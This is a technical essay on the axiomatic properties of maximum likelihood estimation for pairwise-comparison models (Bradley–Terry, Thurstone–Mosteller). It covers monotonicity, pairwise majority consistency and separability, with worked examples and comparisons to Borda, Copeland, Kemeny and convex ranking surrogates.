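The reviewer thought that x, a, b was clearly the right order. But a lost to x 100 times and b lost to x only 99 times, so the condition isn't met and the theorem doesn't apply. Maximum likelihood still gives that order, with Bradley–Terry putting x about 3.5 above a, and a about 3.9 above b. In their *Author Response*, Noothigattu and colleagues agreed that the example made sense, but defended the strict condition as appropriate for data pooled from many people.

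Another reviewer imagined that a beats b many times and loses to it once, that a wins 99 of 100 comparisons with x, and that b wins 10,000 of 100,000 comparisons with x. Here b has more wins over x than a does only because it was compared with x a thousand times as often. The reviewer suggested that the definition might use ratios or differences instead.

Maximum likelihood would violate a version of unanimity based on win rates, and with good reason. Suppose a loses 900 of 1,000 comparisons with x, b wins 900 of 1,000 with y, and x and y split 1,000 evenly. Now add three comparisons, in which a beats b, a beats y, and x beats b. This gives a the better win rate everywhere. It has won its only comparison with b, and it has won 10% against x to b's 0% and 100% against y to b's 90%. But each of these advantages depends on one of the three added comparisons, out of 3,003 in total, and Bradley–Terry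 still puts b more than 4 above a.

Noothigattu and colleagues replied that maximum likelihood might satisfy such a condition if one first rescaled the counts to give every pair the same total, though this could be a disadvantage on other examples. Their own first example is one of these, because after rescaling, a's hundred wins over b would count no more than b's single win over c, producing the three-way tie they wanted to avoid.

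### Monotonicity

Definition 4.1 concerns two datasets that each have a unique estimate, β for the first and β′ for the second. They are identical except that a has more wins over b in the second. Monotonicity requires that, for every alternative x,

β′_b − β_b ≤ β′_x − β_x ≤ β′_a − β_a.

In words, a's extra wins over b must not move any alternative up relative to a or down relative to b. This is stronger than requiring a wider gap between a and b, because it also covers how each compares with every other alternative. Noothigattu and colleagues regard this as part of what a comparison means, and their main result is the theorem that maximum likelihood satisfies it.

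It is easy to show that extra wins for a over b cannot shrink the estimated gap between them. If L(β) is the log-likelihood of the first dataset and the second adds k wins for a over b, the second has log-likelihood L(β) + k · ln F(β_a − β_b). Suppose the new estimate had a smaller gap than the old one. It would then fit the extra wins worse, and it couldn't fit the other comparisons any better, because the old estimate maximizes L. The old estimate would therefore have a higher likelihood on the new data, which contradicts the new estimate being the maximum.

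The effect on the other alternatives is easier to see when there are only three in total, a, b and c. With a fixed at 0, a gains on the others exactly when they move down. For each position of b, ψ(b) is the position of c that makes the data most probable. Moving c doesn't change how well the model fits the comparisons between a and b, so those comparisons don't affect ψ, and the two datasets have the same ψ. The extra wins move b down, so if ψ is an increasing function, c moves down too and a gains on both.

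That ψ is increasing follows from log-concavity. Suppose c is at its best position and b then moves down, which puts c higher relative to b. Because ln F is concave, raising c further now improves the fit to the comparisons between b and c by less than before, or worsens it by more. The comparisons between a and c favour the same position for c as before, so the balance tips and c's best position is lower. In derivatives, ∂²L/∂β_c² is negative and ∂²L/∂β_b∂β_c is positive, so

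ψ′ = −(∂²L/∂β_b∂β_c) / (∂²L/∂β_c²) > 0.

If the data contain no comparisons between b and c, ψ is constant, which is still enough.

Suppose a, b and c have each beaten each of the others once. All three tie, and wherever b is placed, the best position for c is halfway between a and b, so ψ(b) = b/2. After a beats b twice more, Bradley–Terry puts b at −0.84 and c at −0.42, although none of c's results have changed.

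With more alternatives, Noothigattu and colleagues argue by contradiction. They keep a at 0 and suppose that some alternatives are higher in the new estimate than in the old one. Let V be the set of these alternatives and U the rest, which we already know includes b. On the old data, lifting V to its new positions while U stays at its old ones must lower the likelihood, because the old estimate was the unique best fit. In the new estimate, every member of U is at or below its old position, so V is further ahead of U and, by concavity, the same lift still lowers the likelihood. Moving V back to its old positions would therefore improve the new estimate, which contradicts its being the best fit. The added wins don't affect this argument, because neither a nor b moves when V does.

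Theorem 4.2 assumes that F is strictly monotonic, log-concave and differentiable. Strict monotonicity ensures that extra wins for *a* favour a wider lead over *b*. Log-concavity provides the diminishing returns on which the rest of the proof depends. Noothigattu and colleagues use differentiability to write the effect of lifting V as an integral of slopes, but concave functions have diminishing returns whether or not they are smooth, so differentiability appears to be a convenience. The proof also doesn't use the fact that F is a probability, and it works for any loss that is convex and increasing in the loser's lead over the winner, as long as the minimiser is unique.

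### Without log-concavity

Two reviewers asked for a case in which F is not log-concave and monotonicity fails. Noothigattu and colleagues didn't have one. They replied in the *Author Response* that they would like to know more, but that the question is probably difficult. Without log-concavity, it is hard to tell whether an estimate is unique, and finding it is no longer a convex problem.

A small example shows that monotonicity can fail. Let F(d) = 1/2 + arctan(d)/π, the Cauchy distribution function, whose tails are so heavy that ln F is convex when d is well below zero. Suppose b wins 900 of 1,000 comparisons with a, a wins 90 of 100 with c, and c wins its only comparison with b. With a fixed at 0, the estimates are about 3.06 for b and −2.93 for c. If a then wins 800 more comparisons with b, the estimate for b falls to 0, but the estimate for c rises to about −2.81, so the added wins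 reduce a's lead over c.

The cause is c's single win over b. When b is 6 ahead of c, this win pulls c up only weakly, because under a heavy-tailed model it can be explained as noise. Once b has fallen to within 3 of c, the same win pulls about twice as hard. Under a log-concave F, a more surprising result always pulls at least as hard as a less surprising one, so this can't happen.

### Alternatives that take no part

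Noothigattu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three plots for the Thurstone–Mosteller model. For each plot, they drew the win counts among four alternatives at random between 1 and 100, fixed a at 0, and varied the number of b's wins over c from 0 to 100. In all three plots, b rises and c falls, as the theorem predicts.

In the second plot, a and d also swap places, although the added comparisons involve neither of them. This happens because d is compared with b 116 times but with c only 9 times, so d rises with b. There are 148 comparisons between a and b and 136 between a and c, so b's rise and c's fall largely cancel out in their effect on a. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the same counts moves d from about 0.1 below a to about 0.2 above it.

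Definition 4.1 permits this because it restricts only how the two alternatives in the added comparison move relative to the rest. Rubinstein's axiom of independence of irrelevant matches would forbid it, but that axiom doesn't suit data in which alternatives are compared with different opponents.

### Later monotonicity results

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) gave a second proof in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. Their family of models extends Bradley–Terry to graded answers, in which people also indicate how strongly they prefer one alternative. They add a Gaussian prior on the scores, which guarantees a unique estimate for every dataset. They then use diagonally dominant matrices to show that an alternative's score rises when its results improve. This result covers datasets that Definition 4.1 excludes. However, it concerns the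 alternative's own score, whereas Theorem 4.2 concerns its lead over each of the others. It also doesn't cover Thurstone–Mosteller fitted to plain wins and losses.

Both proofs assume that every alternative has its own utility. A model that computes utilities from features can violate monotonicity even if it is linear. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, give an example with two features, where a is (1, 0) and b is (2, 0). Moving a ahead of b requires lowering the weight on the first feature, which also lowers a's score, while an alternative at (0, 1) keeps its score. For a broad class of such models, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, could guarantee only that adding a win for a over b with a small weight doesn't lower a's score relative to b's.

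### Does monotonicity encourage people to take part?

Noothigattu and colleagues describe monotonicity as a kind of participation incentive, since someone who compares a with b knows that the answer can only move the estimates in the desired direction. One reviewer disagreed, using the example of Elo ratings, in which chess players gain or lose points after each game depending on how surprising the result was. Suppose player A is rated 2000 and player B is rated 100. By the usual Elo formula, B should win about one game in 56,000, so A gains almost nothing by winning and loses many points by losing. If the game involves a little more luck than the formula assumes, and B wins one game in a thousand, A can expect to lose points by playing, even though monotonicity holds because every win raises A's rating and every loss lowers it.

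The *Author Response* distinguishes tournaments, in which the alternatives are players who decide whether to compete, from settings in which voters compare alternatives. Noothigattu and colleagues had the second case in mind, and they wrote that monotonicity gives voters exactly the assurance they need: if they report more comparisons, the result will move closer to their opinion.

This is true of the pair that the voter compares, but not necessarily of her opinion as a whole. In the three-way tie, suppose a voter ranks c first, a second and b third. If she truthfully reports that a is better than b, the new order is a, c, b. This correctly places both a and c above b, but it also places a above c, contrary to her preference. This follows from the strong form of monotonicity, because a rises against every alternative, including those she prefers to a. She can counteract this by also reporting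 that c is better than a, if she is asked to compare them.

### Pooled comparisons

Both axioms have a natural meaning for a group. Suppose each person i has utilities β^i and answers according to a random utility model, possibly with a different F for each person. Pareto efficiency for the group would mean that if β^i_a > β^i_b for every i, the model fitted to the pooled answers ranks a above b.

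Definition 3.1 leads to this result if there are enough comparisons. Someone who values a more than b will, on average, choose a over x more often than b over x, for every x. With many answers, the counts will almost certainly reflect this. If everyone's counts satisfy the definition's inequalities, so do the pooled counts, because adding inequalities preserves them. A reviewer asked whether the claim about individual counts could be proved, and Noothigattu and colleagues said it could.

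The number of answers needed can be large. If a person chooses a over x 55% of the time and b over x 50% of the time, then with 100 comparisons of each pair, a will have more wins over x than b only about three times in four. With 10,000 of each, an error is practically impossible. Few people will answer that many questions, but a larger pool of people can supply the answers, provided that pairs are assigned to people at random and each pair comes up about equally often.

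Random assignment matters because without it, a pooled model can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone assigns utility 1 to a and 0 to b, but half the group assigns 4 to x and the other half assigns it −4. Only the first half compares a with x, only the second half compares b with x, and nobody compares a with b. Everyone's answers follow Bradley–Terry. In the pooled data, a almost always loses to x and b almost always beats it. With enough answers, the fitted utility of a is 3 below that of x and the fitted utility of b is 4 above it, so b ends up 7 above a even though everyone prefers a to b. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.2, because the counts don't satisfy Definition 3.1.

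The group version of monotonicity says that if β^i_a, person i's utility for a, increases and all other utilities in the group stay the same, the new pooled estimate should put a at least as far ahead of every other alternative as before. Noothigattu and colleagues use Theorem 4.2 to show that this holds with high probability when person i answers many questions and every pair has the same number of comparisons. When her utility for a rises, some of her answers change from x ≻ a to a ≻ x, for every x. If these changes are made one pair at a time, the theorem implies that a's estimated utility relative to every other alternative never falls. Random variation in her other answers also shifts the estimate, but only slightly, because the estimate is a continuous function of the counts.

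A reviewer found the premise unrealistic and asked why extra wins for *a* over every *x* should appear. The *Author Response* explains that equal numbers of comparisons ensure that person *i* compares *a* with every *x* many times, so if *i*'s utility for *a* rises, *a* wins more often against each *x*. This condition does not hold in a crowdsourced dataset where each person sees only a few pairs. Someone who is never asked about *a* can change her mind about it completely without affecting the estimate.

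## Majority orders and merged datasets: where maximum likelihood departs from them

Because maximum likelihood satisfies monotonicity, extra wins for b over c raise b against every other alternative, and enough of them can rank b above an alternative that beats it head to head. Noothigattu and colleagues used this to prove that maximum likelihood violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC), and used a similar construction to prove that it violates separability.

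### A fit that reverses a majority

Their Definition 5.1 starts from datasets in which one can label the alternatives x₁, …, x_m so that

#{x_i ≻ x_j} > #{x_j ≻ x_i} whenever i < j.

PMC then requires β_{x_i} ≥ β_{x_j} for all i < j in every maximum likelihood estimate. The condition applies only when every pair has a strict majority and the majorities don't form a cycle, so it doesn't apply if even one pair is tied or missing.

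Even so, maximum likelihood fails it on the dataset of 21 comparisons in their Example 5.2. The last column gives the wins that the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts.

| Pair | Observed wins | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3 : 2 | 2.1 : 2.9 |
| a and c | 3 : 2 | 3.9 : 1.1 |
| b and c | 10 : 1 | 9.1 : 1.9 |

The majority order is a, b, c, but the Bradley–Terry utilities are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c, which gives the order b, a, c. The Thurstone–Mosteller utilities are 0, 0.217 and −0.751, which also gives b, a, c.

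The Bradley–Terry figures satisfy the first-order condition, which requires each alternative's expected wins to equal its actual wins. The expected number is 5 · F(−0.316) + 5 · F(1.256) = 2.11 + 3.89 = 6 for a, 2.89 + 9.11 = 12 for b, and 1.11 + 1.89 = 3 for c, all of which match the actual totals. But the prediction for each pair is off by 0.89 wins. The model gives a too few wins over b, b too few over c, and c too few over a. Each alternative therefore gets 0.89 too few wins over one opponent and 0.89 too many over the other, so the errors cancel in its total.

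To see how b got ahead, suppose b had beaten c only 4 times to 1. Every pair would then have five comparisons, a and b would have six wins each, and Bradley–Terry would tie them at about 0.85 above c. By the monotonicity theorem, further wins for b over c can't lower b relative to a, and here each one raises it. So b is ahead of a from 5 wins to 1 onwards, although the comparisons between a and b haven't changed. In Noothigattu and colleagues' plot for Thurstone–Mosteller, b overtakes a at about the same point.

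The individual records also show why no set of scores fits all three pairs. Taken alone, b's 10-to-1 record against c implies a score gap of 2.3. If b keeps that lead over c and a stays above b, then a is at least 2.3 above c and should win at least 91% of their comparisons, but it won 60%. Placing a between b and c gets a's narrow win over b wrong, but it greatly reduces the error in a's predicted record against c.

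Theorem 5.3 extends the failure to every random utility model whose F is strictly monotonic, strictly log-concave and differentiable. In the proof, a has 5 + ε wins and 5 losses against b, and the same record against c, while b beats c 100 times and loses once. When ε is 0, a is even with both, so by symmetry its best position is halfway between them. b's record against c puts b above c, so the order is b, a, c, with a clear gap at each step. The estimate changes continuously with ε, so a small positive ε preserves this order even though a now has a majority against both b and c. Multiplying all the counts by a suitable number removes the fractions.

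The theorem needs only some small ε because it covers many models. Under Bradley–Terry, ε can be as large as 8. At that value, an alternative that has won 13 of 18 comparisons against each of its rivals still comes second.

One reviewer asked whether the result holds for more than three alternatives, and the *Author Response* states that the counterexample extends easily. One way is to add an alternative that scores well below the other three and whose results against them match the fitted model's predictions, so that the other three keep their fitted scores.

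### What Bradley–Terry reads from the data

The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood can be rearranged as

L(β) = Σ_x W_x β_x − Σ n_xy ln(e^(β_x) + e^(β_y))

where W_x is the number of comparisons x has won, n_xy is the number between x and y, and the second sum runs over unordered pairs. Once the n_xy are fixed, the results enter only through the win totals. In statistical terms, the totals are a sufficient statistic. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, include this property among the axiomatic routes to the model and credit the derivation to Bühlmann and Huber (1963).

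The argument reverses a cycle of three wins, one of a over b, one of b over c and one of c over a. Each alternative loses one win and gains another, so its total number of wins doesn't change. Doing this to Example 5.2 gives 2 to 3 for a against b, 4 to 1 for a against c, and 9 to 2 for b against c. The Bradley–Terry estimate stays the same, but the majority order becomes b, a, c, which agrees with the estimate.

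Bradley–Terry therefore gives the same fit to both datasets, even though their majority orders differ. Any method that uses only win totals and the number of comparisons per pair also gives both the same result, so unless it ties a and b, it must contradict the majority in one of them. Bradley–Terry contradicts the majority in the original dataset, where its predictions are off by 0.89 per pair, compared with 0.11 in the altered one. In effect, it fits the original as if it were a noisy version of the altered dataset.

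### Equal counts and the Borda order

In Example 5.2, b and c met 11 times and the other pairs five times each, but b stays first even if all pairs carry equal weight. The win rates of b then add up to 0.4 + 0.91 = 1.31, and those of a to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

The reason is the agreement with the Borda order already seen in the 21 ballots. To prove it in general for n comparisons per pair, divide the first-order condition by n and add F(0) = 1/2 to both sides, as if x had also been compared with itself:

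W_x / n + 1/2 = Σ_y F(β_x − β_y)

The sum now runs over all alternatives, including x, so for every x the right-hand side is the same increasing function, G(t) = Σ_y F(t − β_y), evaluated at t = β_x. A higher utility means a higher total and equal utilities mean equal totals, so the two orders are the same.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates this equivalence from a 2024 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues and warns that it may fail when some pairs have more comparisons than others. With uneven data, Bradley–Terry adjusts for the strength of the opponents, unlike a count of wins.

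### How often the majority loses

Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how common PMC violations are for three alternatives. They generated datasets with majority order a, b, c by drawing the winner's share of the comparisons in each pair uniformly between 0.5 and 1. Thurstone–Mosteller violated PMC in 17.8% of the datasets and Bradley–Terry in 16.6%.

The Bradley–Terry figure can be derived exactly from the Borda equivalence, although their paper does not do so. Let p_ab be the share of comparisons with b that a wins, and let x_ab = 2p_ab − 1 be the majority's margin, with x_ac and x_bc defined in the same way. All three margins are then uniform between 0 and 1. Subtracting losses from wins, still as shares, gives each alternative a score:

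- a scores x_ab + x_ac
- b scores x_bc − x_ab
- c scores −x_ac − x_bc

Bradley–Terry ranks b above a when x_bc > 2x_ab + x_ac, and c above b when x_ab > x_ac + 2x_bc. It can never rank c above a, so the two reversals can't both happen.

For x_bc = t, the condition 2x_ab + x_ac < t defines a right triangle with legs t/2 and t, so its area is t²/4. Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives a volume of 1/12. The other reversal has the same volume by symmetry, so the total is 1/6, or 16.7%, compared with 16.6% from sampling. The majority's first choice loses first place in half of the failures and stays first while b and c swap in the other half.

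Thurstone–Mosteller fails slightly more often because it gives more weight to lopsided records. Under Bradley–Terry, b overtakes a when x_bc exceeds x_ac by more than twice x_ab. Under Thurstone–Mosteller, the multiplier is also close to 2 when c is nearly level with a and b, but it falls to about 1.6 when a and b together win 90% of their comparisons with c.

These percentages assume that margins are uniform and independent. Nothing suggests that real margins are, so the percentages are not forecasts for real datasets. Margins would not be uniform and independent if the answers came from a single random utility model. A reviewer asked whether some choice of utilities would make violations likely, and the *Author Response* argues that none would. With many comparisons of each pair, data from such a model almost certainly satisfy the Pareto condition for every pair of alternatives, and the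 estimate then follows the majority order.

### Merging two datasets

Separability (Definition 6.1) requires that if a has a strictly higher estimated utility than b for both of two datasets, #₁ and #₂, then a must also have a strictly higher utility than b in every estimate for the merged dataset #₁ + #₂. The property seems especially attractive when the comparisons come from different sources. If a ranks above b in separate surveys of two cities, one would expect a to rank above b when the surveys are combined.

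Example 6.2 shows that maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee this. The utilities in the table are Thurstone–Mosteller estimates with a fixed at 0.

| | a against c | c against b | b against a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #₁ | 6 : 4 | 100 : 1 | – | −2.58 | −0.253 |
| #₂ | 6 : 4 | – | 100 : 1 | 2.330 | −0.253 |
| Merged | 12 : 8 | 100 : 1 | 100 : 1 | 0.987 | 1.973 |

Both datasets put a above c, and the merged dataset puts c well above a. Bradley–Terry gives the same three orders.

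In #₁, the only evidence about a is its 6 to 4 record against c, so the model can match that record exactly without making any other prediction worse. The same is true of c in #₂. Merging the datasets creates a cycle in which c beats b, b beats a and a beats c, and no set of utilities can match all three records. Ranking a above c would contradict one of two nearly unanimous results. The fitted Bradley–Terry model instead predicts an expected 0.4 wins for a in its 20 comparisons with c, although a won 12. Noothigattu and colleagues call this behaviour perfectly sensible, which seems right. Theorem 6.3 states that every random utility model with a strictly monotonic, strictly log-concave and differentiable F violates separability, and its proof uses the same kind of symmetry argument as before.

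To estimate how often this happens, they uniformly sampled pairs of datasets with three alternatives, where every two alternatives are compared equally often. Thurstone–Mosteller violated separability for about 1.5% of the pairs of datasets. They expect the rate to rise with the number of alternatives, since more pairs of alternatives could then flip order.

Bradley–Terry never violates separability under this sampling scheme. Merging two balanced datasets gives a balanced dataset, and Bradley–Terry ranks alternatives by total wins in all three. Wins in the merged dataset are the sum of wins in the two parts, so an alternative that is ahead of another in both parts is also ahead in the whole. Bradley–Terry can therefore violate separability only when some pairs are compared more often than others, though it can violate PMC even when the counts are equal. Real sources will usually have covered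 different pairs, so the 1.5% figure is little guide to what happens when they are merged.

Csató (2017), in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*, proves that no ranking method satisfies both self-consistency and order preservation. Self-consistency makes rankings account for the strength of opponents by requiring that a player with better results against equally strong opponents, or equal results against stronger ones, rank higher. Order preservation is a close relative of separability for tournaments in which all players have played the same number of matches. González-Díaz and colleagues had found that most ranking methods violate order preservation, and Csató's theorem explains why.

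In one of Csató's examples, player 1 beats player 4 in the first round while players 2 and 3 sit out. In the second round, 1 draws with 2, and 3 draws with 4. Neither round alone gives a reason to rank 2 above 3. In the combined data, 2 drew with a stronger opponent than 3 did, so self-consistency ranks 2 above 3. A method that ranks each round separately and then combines the rankings loses this information.

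Bradley–Terry is self-consistent wherever its estimates exist. Suppose player i had a better record than player j in Csató's sense but a utility no higher than j's. The model would then give i no better chance of winning than j, so either i's actual total would be higher than j's or its expected total would be lower. Neither is possible, because each player's actual and expected totals must match. Having this property means giving up separability, which seems reasonable when alternatives have faced different opponents.

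### Can one method satisfy all four axioms?

Another reviewer of Noothigattu and colleagues wondered whether failing two of the four axioms was a weakness of maximum likelihood or a sign of something more general. A procedure that gives every alternative the same utility trivially satisfies all four axioms as literally defined, because Pareto efficiency, monotonicity and PMC permit ties, and separability applies only when there is a strict order to preserve. The question becomes interesting if PMC requires the majority order itself, without ties.

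The *Author Response* proposes scoring each alternative by its wins minus its losses, a simple procedure that satisfies the other three axioms. This generalises the Borda count to uneven data. Monotonicity follows directly, because an added win for a over b raises a's score, lowers b's and leaves the others unchanged. Separability holds because scores add when datasets merge. In Example 5.2, however, the scores are 2 for a, 8 for b and −10 for c, and the resulting ranking violates PMC.

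Noothigattu and colleagues state that separability and PMC are incompatible, because every separable procedure is a variant of this counting rule. The conflict can be shown more directly if a procedure treats all alternatives alike and merging in a dataset on which a and b tie never changes their order. In Example 5.2, PMC requires a above b. Suppose a second dataset has six comparisons, in which b beats a twice, a beats c twice and c beats b twice. Each alternative has the same pattern of wins and losses, so all three must tie, and merging this dataset with Example 5.2 should leave a above b. But the merged counts are 3 to 4 for a against b, 5 to 2 for a against c and 10 to 3 for b against c. The majority order is now b, a, c, so PMC requires b above a.

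Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, comes close to having both properties. *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) describes an axiom called reinforcement, which requires that if some rankings win in both of two separate elections, exactly those rankings win in the combined election. Kemeny's rule satisfies this axiom. Young and Levenglick characterised the rule in 1978 by reinforcement, equal treatment of the alternatives and a form of Condorcet consistency.

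But unlike separability, which concerns single pairs, reinforcement concerns whole rankings. In Example 6.2, Kemeny's rule gives a, c, b for #₁ and b, a, c for #₂. These rankings differ, so reinforcement does not constrain the ranking of the merged dataset. For that dataset, Kemeny's rule contradicts the weakest majority in the cycle and gives c, b, a, reversing a and c as maximum likelihood does.

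Copeland's rule gives each alternative one point for every head-to-head contest it wins and half a point for every tied or missing pair. It satisfies every axiom except separability. An added win for a over b can change only the contest between them, and only in a's favour. The table compares these rules under the definitions of Noothigattu and colleagues, using the strict form of PMC.

| Procedure | Pareto efficiency | Monotonicity | PMC | Separability |
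|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (Bradley–Terry or Thurstone–Mosteller) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Wins minus losses | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Copeland's rule | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kemeny's rule | yes | for the two alternatives compared | yes | no |

Maximum likelihood does worst in this table, but the table doesn't measure everything. On #₁ in Example 6.2, wins minus losses puts c above a, because c gets full credit for a hundred wins over b, however weak b is. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this wrong, since the only comparisons between a and c favour a. They also expect random utility models to predict people's answers better. Copeland's rule treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike, and it produces no utilities that could be used to predict answers.

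### When a narrow majority should give way

Noothigattu and colleagues defend the PMC violations as a trade-off in which letting a strong preference prevail means overriding a majority elsewhere. They add that positional scoring rules, which are well established and give points for each position in a ranking, also violate PMC. Someone committed to majority rule could count that against scoring rules. Lederer describes the underlying disagreement as being about intensity of preference. Borda's scores imply that a voter prefers her first choice to her last much more strongly than she prefers it to her second, while Kemeny's rule does not account for such differences.

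The defence would be convincing if all the answers in Example 5.2 came from one person. A record of 3 to 2 is weak evidence, since a would still win at least three comparisons out of five about 36% of the time if b were better by the fitted 0.316. The much longer record against c is also evidence about b, and it would be odd to ignore it. But the conclusion that b is better is tentative, because the best fit that ties a and b has a likelihood only 9% lower than that of the best fit overall.

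Multiplying every count by 100 doesn't change the estimate, but a has now beaten b 300 times out of 500 when the model predicts about 211. That difference is eight standard deviations, too large to attribute to noise. b's record against c counted as evidence about a and b because the model assumed that a single set of utilities lies behind all the answers, and the data now refute that assumption. In large datasets, then, a clear violation of PMC is a sign that the statistical argument for overriding the majority has failed.

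Pooling answers from people who each fit Bradley–Terry perfectly can produce such data. Suppose 60% of people have utilities 2, 0 and −2 for a, b and c, and the other 40% have −2, 2 and 0. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, a beats b 53.6% of the time, a beats c 63.7% of the time, and b beats c 88.1% of the time. The majority order is a, b, c. But b has the highest average win rate, 67% against 59% for a, so Bradley–Terry ranks b first, and collecting more answers does not change this.

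If people's utilities are comparable, this is arguably the better result, because b has an average utility of 0.8 and a only 0.4. But if a's utility to the majority were 20 instead of 2, its average would rise to 11.2, and Bradley–Terry would still rank b narrowly first. The majority already chose a nearly every time, and answers to "which is better?" can't show a stronger preference than that. An apparently strong preference in pooled data is often just wide agreement, so maximum likelihood protects strong preferences only within limits.

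A majoritarian can also object that c affects the order of a and b. Without c in the dataset, every random utility model with a strictly increasing F ranks a above b in Example 5.2, because a won three of their five comparisons. Including c, which loses to both, reverses the result. Whoever decides which alternatives people compare can therefore affect the order of the top two by adding a weak alternative that b beats by a larger margin than a does. Under PMC this cannot happen as long as the pairwise majorities still form a ranking. Borda, however, has a practical advantage when the votes are themselves predictions, because prediction errors affect its results less than those of majority rules.

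## Convex ranking losses and the majority order

Ten years before Noothigattu and colleagues showed that maximum likelihood violates PMC, machine learning researchers had reached much the same result while studying ranking algorithms. Search engines and recommendation systems give each item a score and sort the items by score. In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010), Duchi, Mackey and Jordan asked whether minimising the losses used to learn these scores leads to the ranking developers want. They extended the analysis and proposed a remedy in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (2013).

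They take the best ranking to be the one that gets the fewest pairs wrong. For a given search query, let w_xy be the average weight of the judgments that prefer x to y. In a plain comparison dataset, this is proportional to #{x ≻ y}. The pairwise 0–1 loss of a set of scores β is the total weight of the preferences that the scores contradict:

ℓ(β) = Σ w_xy · 1[β_x < β_y]

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The full definition also counts a tie as an error in one of the two directions. Minimising this loss on a comparison dataset is Kemeny's rule, so if every pair has a strict majority and the majorities form a ranking, that ranking is the only minimiser.

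ℓ is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever two scores cross, so developers minimise a surrogate loss instead, usually a convex one. A surrogate is Fisher-consistent for ℓ if, for every distribution of queries and judgments, driving the expected surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the expected 0–1 loss to its minimum. For a single query, this essentially means that scores in a wrong order can't give a surrogate loss arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value.

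Duchi and colleagues present Fisher consistency as a statistical property, not as an axiom. But on populations whose majorities form a ranking, it is PMC with unlimited data, in the strict form that doesn't allow ties. This is because a loss that sums over comparisons depends only on the proportions of the different answers, so it gives the same result for a dataset as for a population with the same proportions.

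### Cycles

Fisher consistency requires more than PMC because it also covers populations with majority cycles, and Duchi and colleagues show that it conflicts with fast computation for those populations. Their proof uses the feedback arc set problem, which is to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves a directed graph without cycles. Suppose each arrow from x to y stands for one comparison that x won. Any set of scores orders the points, and the comparisons it contradicts are the arrows from a lower score to a higher one. Removing those arrows breaks every cycle, so scores that minimise ℓ solve the problem.

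Feedback arc set is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. But algorithms can minimise most convex functions in polynomial time. Because ℓ takes only finitely many values, getting close enough to the minimum of a consistent surrogate would give an exact minimum of ℓ. Minimising a consistent convex surrogate would therefore solve feedback arc set.

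The conclusion holds even without the assumption about P and NP. Calauzènes and colleagues proved in 2012 that no convex surrogate that learns one score per item is consistent for this loss, according to Ramaswamy and Agarwal's *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014).

To see the obstacle, suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, once each. Three rankings contradict only one comparison: a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. A slight change in the weights can make any one of them the unique best, and a consistent surrogate must then choose it. If the scores stay bounded as the change shrinks to zero, continuity implies that the surrogate for the original cycle has a minimiser corresponding to each of the three rankings. Because the surrogate is convex, every point on the line segment between two minimisers is also a minimiser. But on the segment from the minimiser for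 a, b, c to the one for b, c, a, the scores of a and b are equal at some point, and no scores that tie a with b are optimal for ℓ.

Ramaswamy and Agarwal also proved that, for r items, a convex surrogate can work only if the method learns on the order of r² functions, roughly one per pair. For instance, one can estimate the average weight for each pair by least squares, which is a convex problem, but turning those estimates into the best ranking is still intractable.

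Some other measures of ranking quality are easier to optimise. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a common measure in web search, starts from a relevance score for every item and penalises mistakes near the top of the list most heavily. The best ranking under NDCG sorts items by an average computed separately for each item, and least squares can learn such averages. By contrast, an item's best position under the pairwise 0–1 loss depends jointly on all the pairs.

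### A failure without cycles

The hardness argument doesn't explain why PMC fails, because finding the majority order is easy when it exists. Duchi and colleagues therefore looked at a case in which they expected any reasonable method to succeed. They call a population low-noise if, whenever the majorities favour x over y and y over z,

w_xz − w_zx ≥ (w_xy − w_yx) + (w_yz − w_zy).

The net preference for x over z must be at least as large as the sum of the net preferences for x over y and y over z, which rules out cycles.

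They then considered surrogate losses of the form h(w)·φ(β_x − β_y) for a judgment of weight w favoring x over y, where φ is convex and h(0) = 0. Cross-entropy and hinge loss both have this form. They proved that no loss of this form is Fisher-consistent, even on low-noise populations. A second theorem covers losses that require a wider gap between scores when the preference is stronger.

The proof of the second theorem uses four proportions, which amount to the following 100 comparisons. The last column gives the wins that a fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts.

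| Pair | Observed wins | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 25 : 0 | 24.1 : 0.9 |
| b and c | 1 : 0 | 0.1 : 0.9 |
| a and c | 50 : 24 | 50.9 : 23.1 |

The majority order is a, b, c, and the data meet the low-noise condition exactly, since 26 = 25 + 1. But the Bradley–Terry utilities are 0 for a, −3.26 for b and −0.79 for c, which puts c well above b. Multiplying all the counts by 100 doesn't change this, even though b then wins all 100 of its comparisons with c.

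No other convex φ does better, as long as φ has a negative slope at zero, which consistency requires even with two alternatives. Each comparison pulls the winner's score up and the loser's down with strength −φ′(d), where d is the winner's lead. Because φ is convex, the pull never gets stronger as the lead grows. At the minimum of the total loss, the pulls on each alternative cancel out.

Suppose the minimum had a above b above c, and let g be the pull of one of a's wins over b. Since 25 such losses pull b down and only one win pulls it up, that win must have a pull of 25g. Each of c's 24 wins over a contradicts the scores, so it pulls at least as hard as b's win over c, which agrees with them. Together they pull a down with a strength of at least 24 × 25g = 600g. The 75 comparisons that a won pull it up with a strength of at most 75g, because a's lead over c is larger than its lead over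 b. These forces can't balance. (If g were zero or negative, nothing would pull a up to offset c's wins.)

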